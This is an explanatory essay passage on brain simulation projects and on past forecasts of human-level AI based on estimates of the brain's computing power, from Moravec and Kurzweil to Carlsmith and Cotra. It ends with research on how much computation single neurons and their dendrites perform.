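- EBRAINS, an online collection of more than a thousand datasets, with software and access to supercomputers;
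- a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain;
- models of individual patients' brains, which doctors were testing in a clinical trial to plan surgery for epilepsy;
- two kinds of computer, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, whose parts communicate by pulses as neurons do.

These are useful, and the panel judged the project a success against the goal of building infrastructure, but the panel's summary does not list a simulated human brain among the achievements.

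Blue Brain, which the Swiss government funded separately, closed at the end of 2024. Its largest reconstruction covered much of the rat's touch cortex with 4.2 million detailed neurons, about 1/20,000 of the number in a human brain. The team released its software and models, and a new non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, took them over. Others have since added more biological detail instead of more neurons. *A multiscale electro-metabolic model of a rat neocortical circuit*, from 2025, simulates about 28,000 neurons, fewer than the 2015 block, but includes their energy supply, glia and blood vessels.

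### Simulation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have begun to produce the missing wiring data for small brains. In October 2024, an international consortium called FlyWire published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, traced from thousands of electron-microscope images. In 2025, researchers at the Janelia campus in Virginia published a wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord.

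Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model from the fly's wiring diagram. Each neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold, and the strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts. So a wiring diagram with very simple neurons can predict part of an animal's behavior, which suggests that detailed wiring may matter more than the detailed neurons Markram modeled. But feeding is an instinct that depends on a small circuit, and the model cannot learn.

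A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each neuron responds. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues filled in these missing properties by building a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and training it to detect motion, using methods borrowed from machine learning. The activity of its units then matched recordings of real neurons from 26 earlier studies. The researchers needed to know what the circuit was for, as the critics of 2014 had argued.

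Larger simulations use much poorer data. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese partners ran a model of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model took about half a minute to simulate one second of brain activity. In 2024 Wenlian Lu, Jianfeng Feng and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published simulations, run on 14,012 graphics processors, with as many neurons as a human brain.

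| Simulation | Neurons | Model of each neuron | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain's rat cortex, 2015 | 31,000 | Branches and ion channels | Inferred from shapes |
| Shiu's fly brain, 2024 | Over 125,000 | A single point | Traced from one fly |
| Allen Institute's mouse cortex, 2025 | About 9 million | Branches and ion channels | Estimated from data on cell types and regions |
| Fudan's human-scale model, 2024 | Up to 86 billion | A single point | Brain scans |

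Brain scans show thick bundles of fibres, not individual connections, so the Fudan model reproduces broad patterns of activity but not a person's thoughts. The mouse model has no plasticity. In 2012, IBM's researchers had simulated 530 billion very simple neurons, several times as many as a human brain has, but the simulation could not do anything a brain does.

The mouse model had about 290 times as many detailed neurons as the 2015 block, so this kind of simulation has grown much faster since 2015 than it did before. At the new pace, a human-sized simulation would be possible in the early 2040s. But that forecast is about supercomputers, which were never the main obstacle. Whether a simulation needs to include ion channels and branches at all also affects estimates of the brain's computing power.

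### When neuroscientists expect an emulation

Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists when someone would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. Their definition was demanding. An emulation had to copy the causal structure of a brain so closely that nobody could tell its responses from those of the original. Each respondent gave the years by which he or she was 10%, 50% and 90% confident. The table shows the median answers:

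| | Neurons | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | About 86 billion | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Markram had expected a simulated human brain 106 years before the median respondent did. The answer for the worm is more informative, because biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986 and any laptop can simulate 302 neurons. If computing power were the main problem, someone would have emulated a worm long ago. The main obstacle is that researchers don't know how each neuron responds and how its connections change.

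Around 70% of the neuroscientists surveyed thought that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and their strengths, but respondents disagreed about how fine the detail in an emulation would have to be. They put the chance that a perfectly preserved brain would hold enough information for an emulation at 40%, or 62% if scientists had also recorded the animal's neurons while it was alive.

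These dates are only moderately reliable. The response rate was about 7% among people invited from a computational neuroscience conference and 12% among specialists in memory. Respondents chose from a fixed list of years with none between 2095 and 2125, so the human date looks more precise than it is. Expertise in memory made little difference to the answers. Only about 10% of respondents gave emulation of a human less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

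### Expertise on both sides

Markram's forecast failed. Although a defender could say that he never got to carry out his plan, he was already far behind when he lost control of the Human Brain Project in 2015. Six of his ten years had passed, and his own team's best simulation was millions of times smaller than a human brain.

Markram knew as much about the cortex as almost anyone, and his method worked as he claimed on a small scale. His mistake was to infer a date from it. Computers did become fast enough for large simulations, but he also needed to know the wiring and the properties of every type of synapse, and he needed a way to tell whether a result was correct. Progress on these is not predictable, as it was for decades with computer chips. He was also asking for money, and confident dates help to raise it.

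Leading neuroscientists would have given different answers in 2009. The hundreds who signed the letter had the same kind of training as Markram, and they were right. This was partly because they had less at stake in the forecast, although they too were competing for the money. They never gave a date, and they were judging whether the plan was sound, which is easier than forecasting when something will happen.

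### The claim that AI must wait for neuroscience

Markram was optimistic about simulating the brain and expected it to help build intelligent machines. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and paid for the Allen Institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves shared the second belief but not the first. In October 2011 they published an essay in *MIT Technology Review* against Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects a "singularity", a runaway improvement of machines smarter than people, around 2045. Their argument had four steps:

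1. Faster computers are not enough for human-level intelligence. Someone also has to write the software.
2. To write it, programmers must first understand in detail how the brain produces thought, or else invent the whole design from scratch.
3. Understanding gets harder as it goes deeper, because each discovery about the brain reveals more complexity. They called this the "complexity brake".
4. Human-level software is therefore very unlikely by 2045, and people will probably still be wondering about the singularity at the end of the century.

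Kurzweil replied that the genome is too small to hold a design as complicated as they imagined, and Zador later made a similar argument. Kurzweil also pointed out that Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had got its knowledge by reading documents.

The third step has held up well as a forecast about neuroscience. The Human Brain Project spent ten years and hundreds of millions of euros, and its field still can't emulate a worm. The argument went wrong at the second step, which assumes that people must understand a mind before they can make a machine that does what minds do. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, five months before Markram's hologram was due, and ChatGPT came out while the Human Brain Project was still running. Neither used brain simulation. Their developers got the idea of a learning network partly from the connectionists' picture of the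 brain, which was decades old and very simple.

Allen and Greaves allowed that AI could be designed from scratch, which is arguably how language models were made. But the two expected this to be at least as hard as working from a theory of the brain, because they imagined programmers writing the design. Training produced it instead, and researchers are still trying to understand how the resulting networks work. Given what these models can already do, most skilled intellectual work doesn't require a detailed theory of the brain. Such a theory might still be needed for whatever today's models can't do, and the date that Allen and Greaves disputed is nineteen years away.

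## Forecasting AI from the brain's computing power

Ray Kurzweil got the dates that Allen and Greaves disputed largely from one number, the amount of computation a human brain performs each second. He was following a method that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used since the 1970s:

1. Estimate how fast a computer must be to do what the brain does.
2. Extend the trend in computer speeds and prices to find the year when such a computer will exist, or will be cheap enough for researchers to use.
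3. Take that year as the forecast for human-level AI, perhaps adding some years for the software.

The usual unit is now the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. Older estimates count instructions or "calculations" instead, but the estimates are so rough that the difference hardly matters.

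The price of computing has fallen at a fairly steady rate for decades, which makes the second step possible. The method also tolerates large errors in the first step. If the price falls tenfold every five years, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is ten times too low makes the forecast date only five years too early.

### Moravec's retina

As a student in the early 1970s, Moravec tried to make a computer see in three dimensions and found it hopelessly slow. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec thought that speed was the obstacle, and set out to estimate how much was needed. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did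 a similar job:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports on edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, so it makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina.
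4. Matching the brain should take 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The third step is the weakest. By Moravec's own counts, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would multiply by only 1,000 and give 10¹² instead. He had scaled that way in the 1980s, but switched to volume because the brain's neurons tend to be larger than the retina's.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set out how his forecasts had changed:

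| Made in | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, with funding on the scale of the Apollo programme | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

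His hardware forecasts were good. By 1998 the fastest supercomputers did a few trillion operations a second, as he had predicted twenty years earlier. By 2025 a graphics card for video games reached about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for roughly $2,000, so his last forecast also looks sound. The supercomputers of 1998 were not intelligent, but by then he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold. His last date was later than his first mostly because he changed his mind about how much anyone would pay for the hardware.

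Moravec didn't expect intelligence to arrive with the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with computers of this speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. He also foresaw that companies would train their robots on large computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones in the robots, and copy the result into every robot they sold.

### Kurzweil's dates

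Kurzweil's estimate was higher, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which he got by multiplying 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second each. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing in about twenty years. His 2005 book used 10¹⁶ for a program that does what the brain's regions do, and 10¹⁹ for one that also reproduces the finer workings of each neuron. A timeline in Computerwoche dates his predictions to 2020 for a $1,000 computer with 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 2025 for a simulation of the whole brain, and 2030 for machines that match human intelligence "in range and subtlety".

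He also predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person in conversation. That forecast is still open. GPT-4.5 has passed for human in five-minute chats, but the rules of his bet on the forecast require two-hour interviews.

Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045 for the singularity, came from a second calculation, which AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations a second, and calculated that by the mid-2040s the world would build a billion times that much computing capacity each year. AI Impacts points out that it is unclear why the threshold should be a billion.

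Kurzweil's price forecast for 2020 was wrong. A data-centre chip that cost about $10,000 that year performed roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s, a thousandth of what he had expected. Gaming graphics cards gave more FLOP/s per dollar but still fell short by a factor of hundreds.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴ calculations a second. He also wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which means that the amount doubled about every 16 months. At that rate, the hundredfold reduction should have brought forward the date when hardware matches the brain by about nine years, but he kept his forecasts of human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

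One defence of Kurzweil's forecast is that his date never depended on hardware alone. He wrote in 2005 that enough computing power was "necessary but not sufficient", and expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. AI Impacts objects that he never showed that this research would finish on time. That research has not produced the software of today's AI. If a machine passes his test by 2029, he will have been right about the date but largely wrong about how it would happen.

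### Legg's forecast

Shane Legg had closer ties to neuroscience. In December 2009, a year before he co-founded DeepMind, he was a researcher under Peter Dayan at the Gatsby Unit in London, which studies the mathematics of brains and learning. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave a probability distribution for when "roughly human level" AI would arrive. The most likely year was 2025, the mean was 2028, and he was 90% sure that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

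Legg thought that computing power was already unlikely to be the obstacle and that the question was whether anyone would find the right algorithms. He did not calculate when computers would match the brain, but he forecast that the fastest supercomputer would reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020. This happened in 2022.

Neuroscience gave Legg some hints about algorithms. Experiments had shown that the brain learns from reward much as a method called temporal difference learning does, by adjusting its predictions when they turn out to be wrong. He took this as evidence that such learning belongs in a general AI. He expected research on the cortex to be of little use to AI designers for at least five years, and guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex within ten. That was a good forecast, since the Transformer appeared in 2017 and GPT-2 in 2019, although neither was among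 the methods he listed. He thought even less of cognitive science, which he found "almost like philosophy". When a commenter told him that Joshua Tenenbaum, one of the cognitive scientists behind the Characters Challenge, disagreed strongly with his dates, Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

Legg based the date on trends in computation and data, not on neuroscience. He wrote in 2009 that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had formed his view around 2001, after reading an earlier book by Kurzweil. He had concluded that computation and data would both grow exponentially for decades, that this would reward whoever found algorithms able to use them, and that in the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. This forecast, which used the human lifetime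 as a rough marker, describes the 2020s well.

Legg told Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he has since made the same forecast for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would be capable of achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

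### Carlsmith's four methods

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the most careful estimate of the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts, including Anthony Zador, and compared four methods.

The first method, which he trusted most, adds up what the brain's cells do. This "mechanistic" approach estimates how many FLOP/s a model would need to reproduce the signals that neurons send each other, since a process inside a cell can affect thought only if it changes those signals.

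The second method is to find a part of the brain whose job a program can do and scale up from it, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith (2020) objected in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates movement, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to the light. Neural networks that outperform other models at predicting the retina's output on natural images need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The whole brain could be anywhere from 1,000 to a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, volume or energy. Scaling up from these networks therefore gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain, compared with 10¹² to 10¹⁵ from Moravec's figure.

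Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power from the visual cortex. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people uses 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up. The primary visual cortex has very roughly 1% of the brain's neurons, so if it did nothing but classify photographs, the whole brain would need 10¹² FLOP/s. The true figure is presumably higher, because the visual cortex does far more than that.

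The third method uses physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits a second. In *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg got 1.6 × 10²² using a lower energy per bit. This maximum limits the brain's computation only if each useful operation erases at least one bit. Carlsmith found the argument persuasive but not conclusive.

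The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information between their parts. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that the brain crosses 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections per second, at most about ten times what supercomputers of the time could do. Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly.

### The multiplication

For the mechanistic method, Carlsmith starts with the brain's synapses and the rate at which neurons fire electrical pulses, or spikes. A model has to calculate the effect that each spike reaching a synapse has on the next neuron.

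| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP for each spike at each synapse | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing when it fires, which again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. He thinks that learning would probably fit in the same range, and that other processes, such as slow chemical signals, matter but need less computation.

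The firing rate is the easiest factor to estimate. Sandberg cites a calculation that if neurons fired more than about three times a second on average, they would use more energy than the brain consumes. The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of about ten. The computation per spike is the least certain, because neuroscientists cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into output while an animal is behaving. Some suspect that single neurons compute much more than Carlsmith's simple models allow.

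The estimate also depends on how the model handles time and which equations it uses for the neuron. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond does 1,000 updates per synapse per second, while one that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives does one or fewer. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations that Markram's team used take about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for one segment of a neuron, while a simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13. With one segment per neuron, the whole brain would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations and 10¹⁵ with Izhikevich's model.

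Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He warned that he is not a neuroscientist, that the field has no consensus, and that the experts he consulted were probably more sympathetic than average to low numbers. A FLOP/s estimate also leaves out memory, which can be the limit. When Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections, so his program recomputed them at every step.

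These conclusions are about how much computing power is enough, which may be more than AI needs. Carlsmith compares his project to planning a brick bridge by studying an old one. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but someone might build a bridge with far fewer. He also says that the right software might be very hard to create, so his estimate doesn't predict when general AI will arrive.

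### Cotra's biological anchors

Training a neural network takes far more computation than using it. One image-recognition network uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. Moravec and Kurzweil had based their dates on the cost of running a machine. In 2020 Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his analysis to estimate the cost of training one instead. Her target was "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method worked as follows:

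1. **Running.** Assume that the model will use about as much computation per second as the brain.
2. **Training.** Use facts from biology, the "anchors", to guess how much computation it takes to produce such a model. The lowest guess is what one brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest is everything that the nervous systems of all our ancestors computed during evolution, well over 10⁴⁰ FLOP.
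3. **Averaging.** Give each anchor a weight and combine them into a range of possible requirements.
4. **Algorithms.** Lower the requirement every year, as researchers find ways to get the same result with less computation.
5. **Dates.** Forecast how much computation a company will be able to buy for one training run, from chip prices and willingness to spend, and find when it meets the requirement.

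The middle anchors assume that the model learns as neural networks do now, from a huge number of examples. The computation each example takes depends on how long the model has to run before it gets feedback on its performance. Suppose training takes 10¹⁴ examples (an invented number) and the model uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If each example lasts a second, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP. If each lasts an hour, it takes 3.6 × 10³², and if each lasts a year, about 3 × 10³⁶.

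Cotra's central estimate was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

### Why the dates came out too late

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He used a 2025 report card by John Crox on a related model, with measurements from the research institute Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. She had not accounted for training runs getting longer, and she badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected about 30% a year, but it was about 200%, so each year researchers could get the same result with a third of the computation they had needed the year before.

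"Effective compute" combines growth in computation with gains in algorithmic efficiency. By Epoch's figures, the computation in the largest training runs grew 3.6 times a year and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient, so effective compute grew 10.7 times a year. The forecast was for effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. The match with the 3.6 for computation alone is a coincidence. If the forecast included a 1.3-fold yearly gain from algorithms, the remaining growth was about 2.8-fold. Algorithms would then account for roughly three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth on a logarithmic scale.

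Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image-recognition networks, according to a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten. In that study, the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months, which is about 70% progress a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that doesn't exist yet. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like matching the 2012 network. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part than on any other, and the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out at the time that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

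The brain estimate mattered much less than the growth rate. Alexander describes the distance to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude, meaning a factor of 10¹²:

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, this takes about 22 years, and at 10.7 it takes less than 12. A tenfold error in the brain estimate changes the date by about 1.8 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. The top and bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ and 10¹³, give dates only four to seven years apart. This calculation is simpler than Cotra's model, in which spending eventually grows more slowly, but it shows why decades of argument about neurons had so little effect on the forecast date.

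Nobody has built AGI yet, so it is too early to say that the anchors were right. Alexander could only compare Cotra's date with what forecasters believe now. With Epoch's numbers, the related model gives 2030, which he notes "matches the current vibes". If AGI takes until 2045, then Cotra's anchors were too low, and her low estimate of algorithmic progress partly cancelled the error.

### Yudkowsky's objection

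Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since about 2000, argued in 2021 that this approach is mistaken because brains and machines use computation differently. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers use energy differently from brains. He thought the same was true of operations per second, because the amount of computation AGI needs depends on the algorithm, and a better algorithm could need vastly less.

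Sandberg had similarly noted that a computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. He concluded that the brain is "merely a proof of existence", and that other systems might do the same mental tasks with far less or far more computation.

The usual reply is that the anchors, like Carlsmith's bridge, are estimates of how much computation is probably enough for AGI, not how much it must use, and that better algorithms would only bring the date forward. This answers the comparison with watts. It is less convincing as a defence of a particular year, because computation is enough only for someone who also has the software. Cotra had to assume that training a large network of roughly the current kind, with enough computation, would find that software.

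Evidence since 2020 favours Cotra on that assumption. Astral Codex Ten reports that progress has mostly been smooth and has come from larger training runs, and that the entirely new kind of AI Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. The closest thing to it was reasoning models such as o1, which arrived in 2024. But Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would come before the 2050s, because either current methods would succeed sooner or people would find better ones. Most forecasters now agree with him on the timing.

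### Compared with present models

The sizes of the best models are secret, so Llama 3.1 has to stand in for them. Using a network of this kind takes about two FLOP per connection for each piece of a word, and training takes about six. With 405 billion connections and 15 trillion word pieces of training text, the numbers are:

| | Estimate from the brain | Llama 3.1, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Running (FLOP/s) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, best guess 10¹⁵ | 2.4 × 10¹³ at 30 word pieces a second |
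| Training (FLOP) | 10²⁴ for a childhood and youth | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Memory (terabytes) | 100, at Moravec's one byte per synapse | 0.8 |

Llama 3.1 writes 30 word pieces a second, faster than anyone can speak, using about a fortieth of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's computing power. By the same estimate, training the model took 36 times as much computation as a brain performs during a human upbringing. The computation used in training would keep the model writing at that speed for about 48,000 years.

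The estimate is therefore not a minimum on the computing power needed for fluent conversation or much other intellectual work, and Carlsmith never said it was. It might still be a minimum for doing everything a person can do, since Llama 3.1 can do far less than that.

The brain's computing power did not give a useful date for running AI either. A supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, and Fugaku reached about 400 times that in 2020. Since 2022, a single chip costing around $30,000 has been able to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In each case the hardware existed before anyone had software that could use it to match a person. The lowest training anchor failed more clearly, because several companies have used well over 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model without producing AGI. Evidently, people either learn more from a given amount of computation than these networks do or, as Zador would say, start with something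 that the estimate leaves out. The evolution anchor still requires far more computation than companies can afford, so no result has tested it.

The estimates can rule out extremely pessimistic forecasts. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss calculated that a computer with the abilities of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of what humanity uses, and that computers would take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency at the current rate of improvement. Sandberg replied that this implied about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than most estimates for the brain, and that a machine need not do a task the way a brain does. A server that runs a model like Llama 3.1 draws about 10 kilowatts, a billionth of Krauss's figure, and can answer many people at once.

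## Dendrites and the case for a higher estimate of brain computing power

A large neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs, most of them on its dendrites, the branches that carry signals towards the cell body. The units in Llama 3.1, like those in the networks of the 1980s, add up their weighted inputs and apply one simple function to the total. Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, assumes that simulating a real neuron takes little more computation than simulating one of these units. Some neuroscientists think a single neuron does as much computation as a whole network, because its dendrites process the inputs before they reach the cell body. If so, the brain's computing power could be millions of times higher than Carlsmith's guess.

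### A neuron as a two-layer network

In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel argued that a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, works like a two-layer network. In their model, each branch adds up its own inputs and transforms the sum. The cell body then adds up the branches' results and determines whether the neuron fires.

Suppose each branch squares the sum of its inputs. Four active synapses of strength 1 on the same branch then contribute 4² = 16, but on four separate branches they contribute 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. A unit that only adds its inputs gets 4 in both cases. Poirazi and her colleagues tested their two-layer model on a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell. According to Carlsmith's summary, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the cell's output, compared with 82% for a single-layer network.

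In a real neuron, electrical events inside the branches take the place of the squaring. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) describe three kinds in *Local processors*. The most important here depends on NMDA receptors, channels at synapses that open only if the sending neuron has released the chemical glutamate and the voltage in the branch is already high enough to expel a magnesium ion that blocks the channel. A single input therefore does little through these channels. But when several neighbouring inputs arrive at about the same time, they raise the voltage enough to open the channels, which raises it further. The resulting NMDA spike spreads only about 30 micrometres along the branch but lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds. The other two kinds are calcium spikes, which start in the long upper dendrite and can make the neuron fire a burst, and sodium spikes, which are small and last only milliseconds.

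The order of the inputs matters too. In 2010 Tiago Branco, Beverley Clark and Michael Häusser found that a branch responds more strongly when its synapses become active in sequence from the tip towards the cell body than in the opposite order. A unit that only adds its inputs would respond equally to both orders.

### Copying one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how large an artificial network has to be to copy a neuron. They published the final version in a journal in 2021. Their method had four steps:

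1. They took an existing computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's touch cortex. Like Blue Brain's neurons, it has realistic branches and ion channels.
2. They sent random spikes to excitatory and inhibitory synapses all over the branches, and recorded the cell's voltage and output spikes at every millisecond.
3. They trained artificial networks to predict that output from the recent history of all the inputs.
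4. They varied the size and design of the networks and tested them on new input patterns.

Each network's score was the chance that it rated a random millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain a spike than a random millisecond without one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Simulated neuron | Network that copied it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neuron that only adds up its inputs | One hidden unit | 0.997 |
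| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Complete layer 5 cell | Seven layers of 128 channels | 0.991 |

A channel is a unit that applies the same weights at every moment in time. Networks without channels failed to copy the complete cell, however deep or wide they were. *Dendrites and Efficiency* (Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi, 2023) gives a range of five to eight layers for the published version.

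The comparison without NMDA receptors is the most informative because the researchers changed only one thing about the cell. Most of the difficulty of copying the cell came from these receptors, partly because without them, inputs to the farthest branches had almost no effect on the output, so the network had less to copy. A network with only four hidden units could copy a single branch with nine NMDA synapses, and it also predicted the effect of input order that Branco and his colleagues had found.

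This result bears on the connectionists' argument from the brain's speed, which counted each neuron as one step. If a neuron counts as seven layers, the ten steps that Sutskever allowed for a tenth of a second correspond to about 70 layers, which is closer to the roughly 150 layers of the best image classifiers of 2015. The match is loose, however, because Beniaguev and colleagues point out that a neuron learns only at its synapses. These correspond to the first layer, and the other six are fixed.

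### Human neurons

Neuroscientists can also study living human neurons, using tissue that surgeons remove when they treat epilepsy or tumours. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported calcium spikes in human dendrites that were largest when the input only just reached the threshold and smaller when it was stronger. So in their model, a dendrite responded to either of two groups of inputs but not to both together, an operation called "exclusive or". A unit that adds its inputs and compares the total with a threshold can't do this, because if each group alone is enough to reach the threshold, both together are too.

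Gidon's finding shows that one dendrite can compute an exclusive or, which a single standard artificial unit cannot do. The finding has little effect on the estimate of the brain's computing power, though, because two or three standard units can compute an exclusive or using a few FLOP.

The Jerusalem group later compared human and rat neurons in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, final version 2026). They trained the same network to copy simulations of different cells, and the worse it copied a cell, the more complex they rated the cell. The sample consisted of 12 human and 12 rat neurons, according to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power of individual brain cells*. Deeper networks did better on both species, but at each depth they did worse on the human cells.

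The size and shape of human neurons probably explain the difference. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (2026) cites measurements showing that the dendrites of a human neuron in layers 2 and 3 total 11.6 millimetres in length, compared with 5.5 millimetres in rodents. Shapira and colleagues report that, in simulations, a human cell can have about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once and a rat cell about 14. But a lower score for one network doesn't show how much larger a network would have to be to copy the human cell equally well, so the comparison can't provide a new estimate of the whole brain's computing power.

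### From one neuron to the whole brain

Carlsmith worked out what the Jerusalem result would imply, using the seven-layer network from the preprint:

1. In the first layer, 128 channels each look at 35 time steps of 1,278 inputs. That takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million operations, each a multiplication followed by an addition.
2. The other six layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or about 3.4 million.
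3. The total is roughly 10 million operations for each simulated millisecond, or 10¹⁰ a second. Each counts as two FLOP, so one neuron costs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
4. For 10¹¹ neurons, the brain comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The simple count of one FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse gives only 100 to 10,000 FLOP/s for one neuron and 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. An estimate based on the copying network is 2 million to 200 million times higher.

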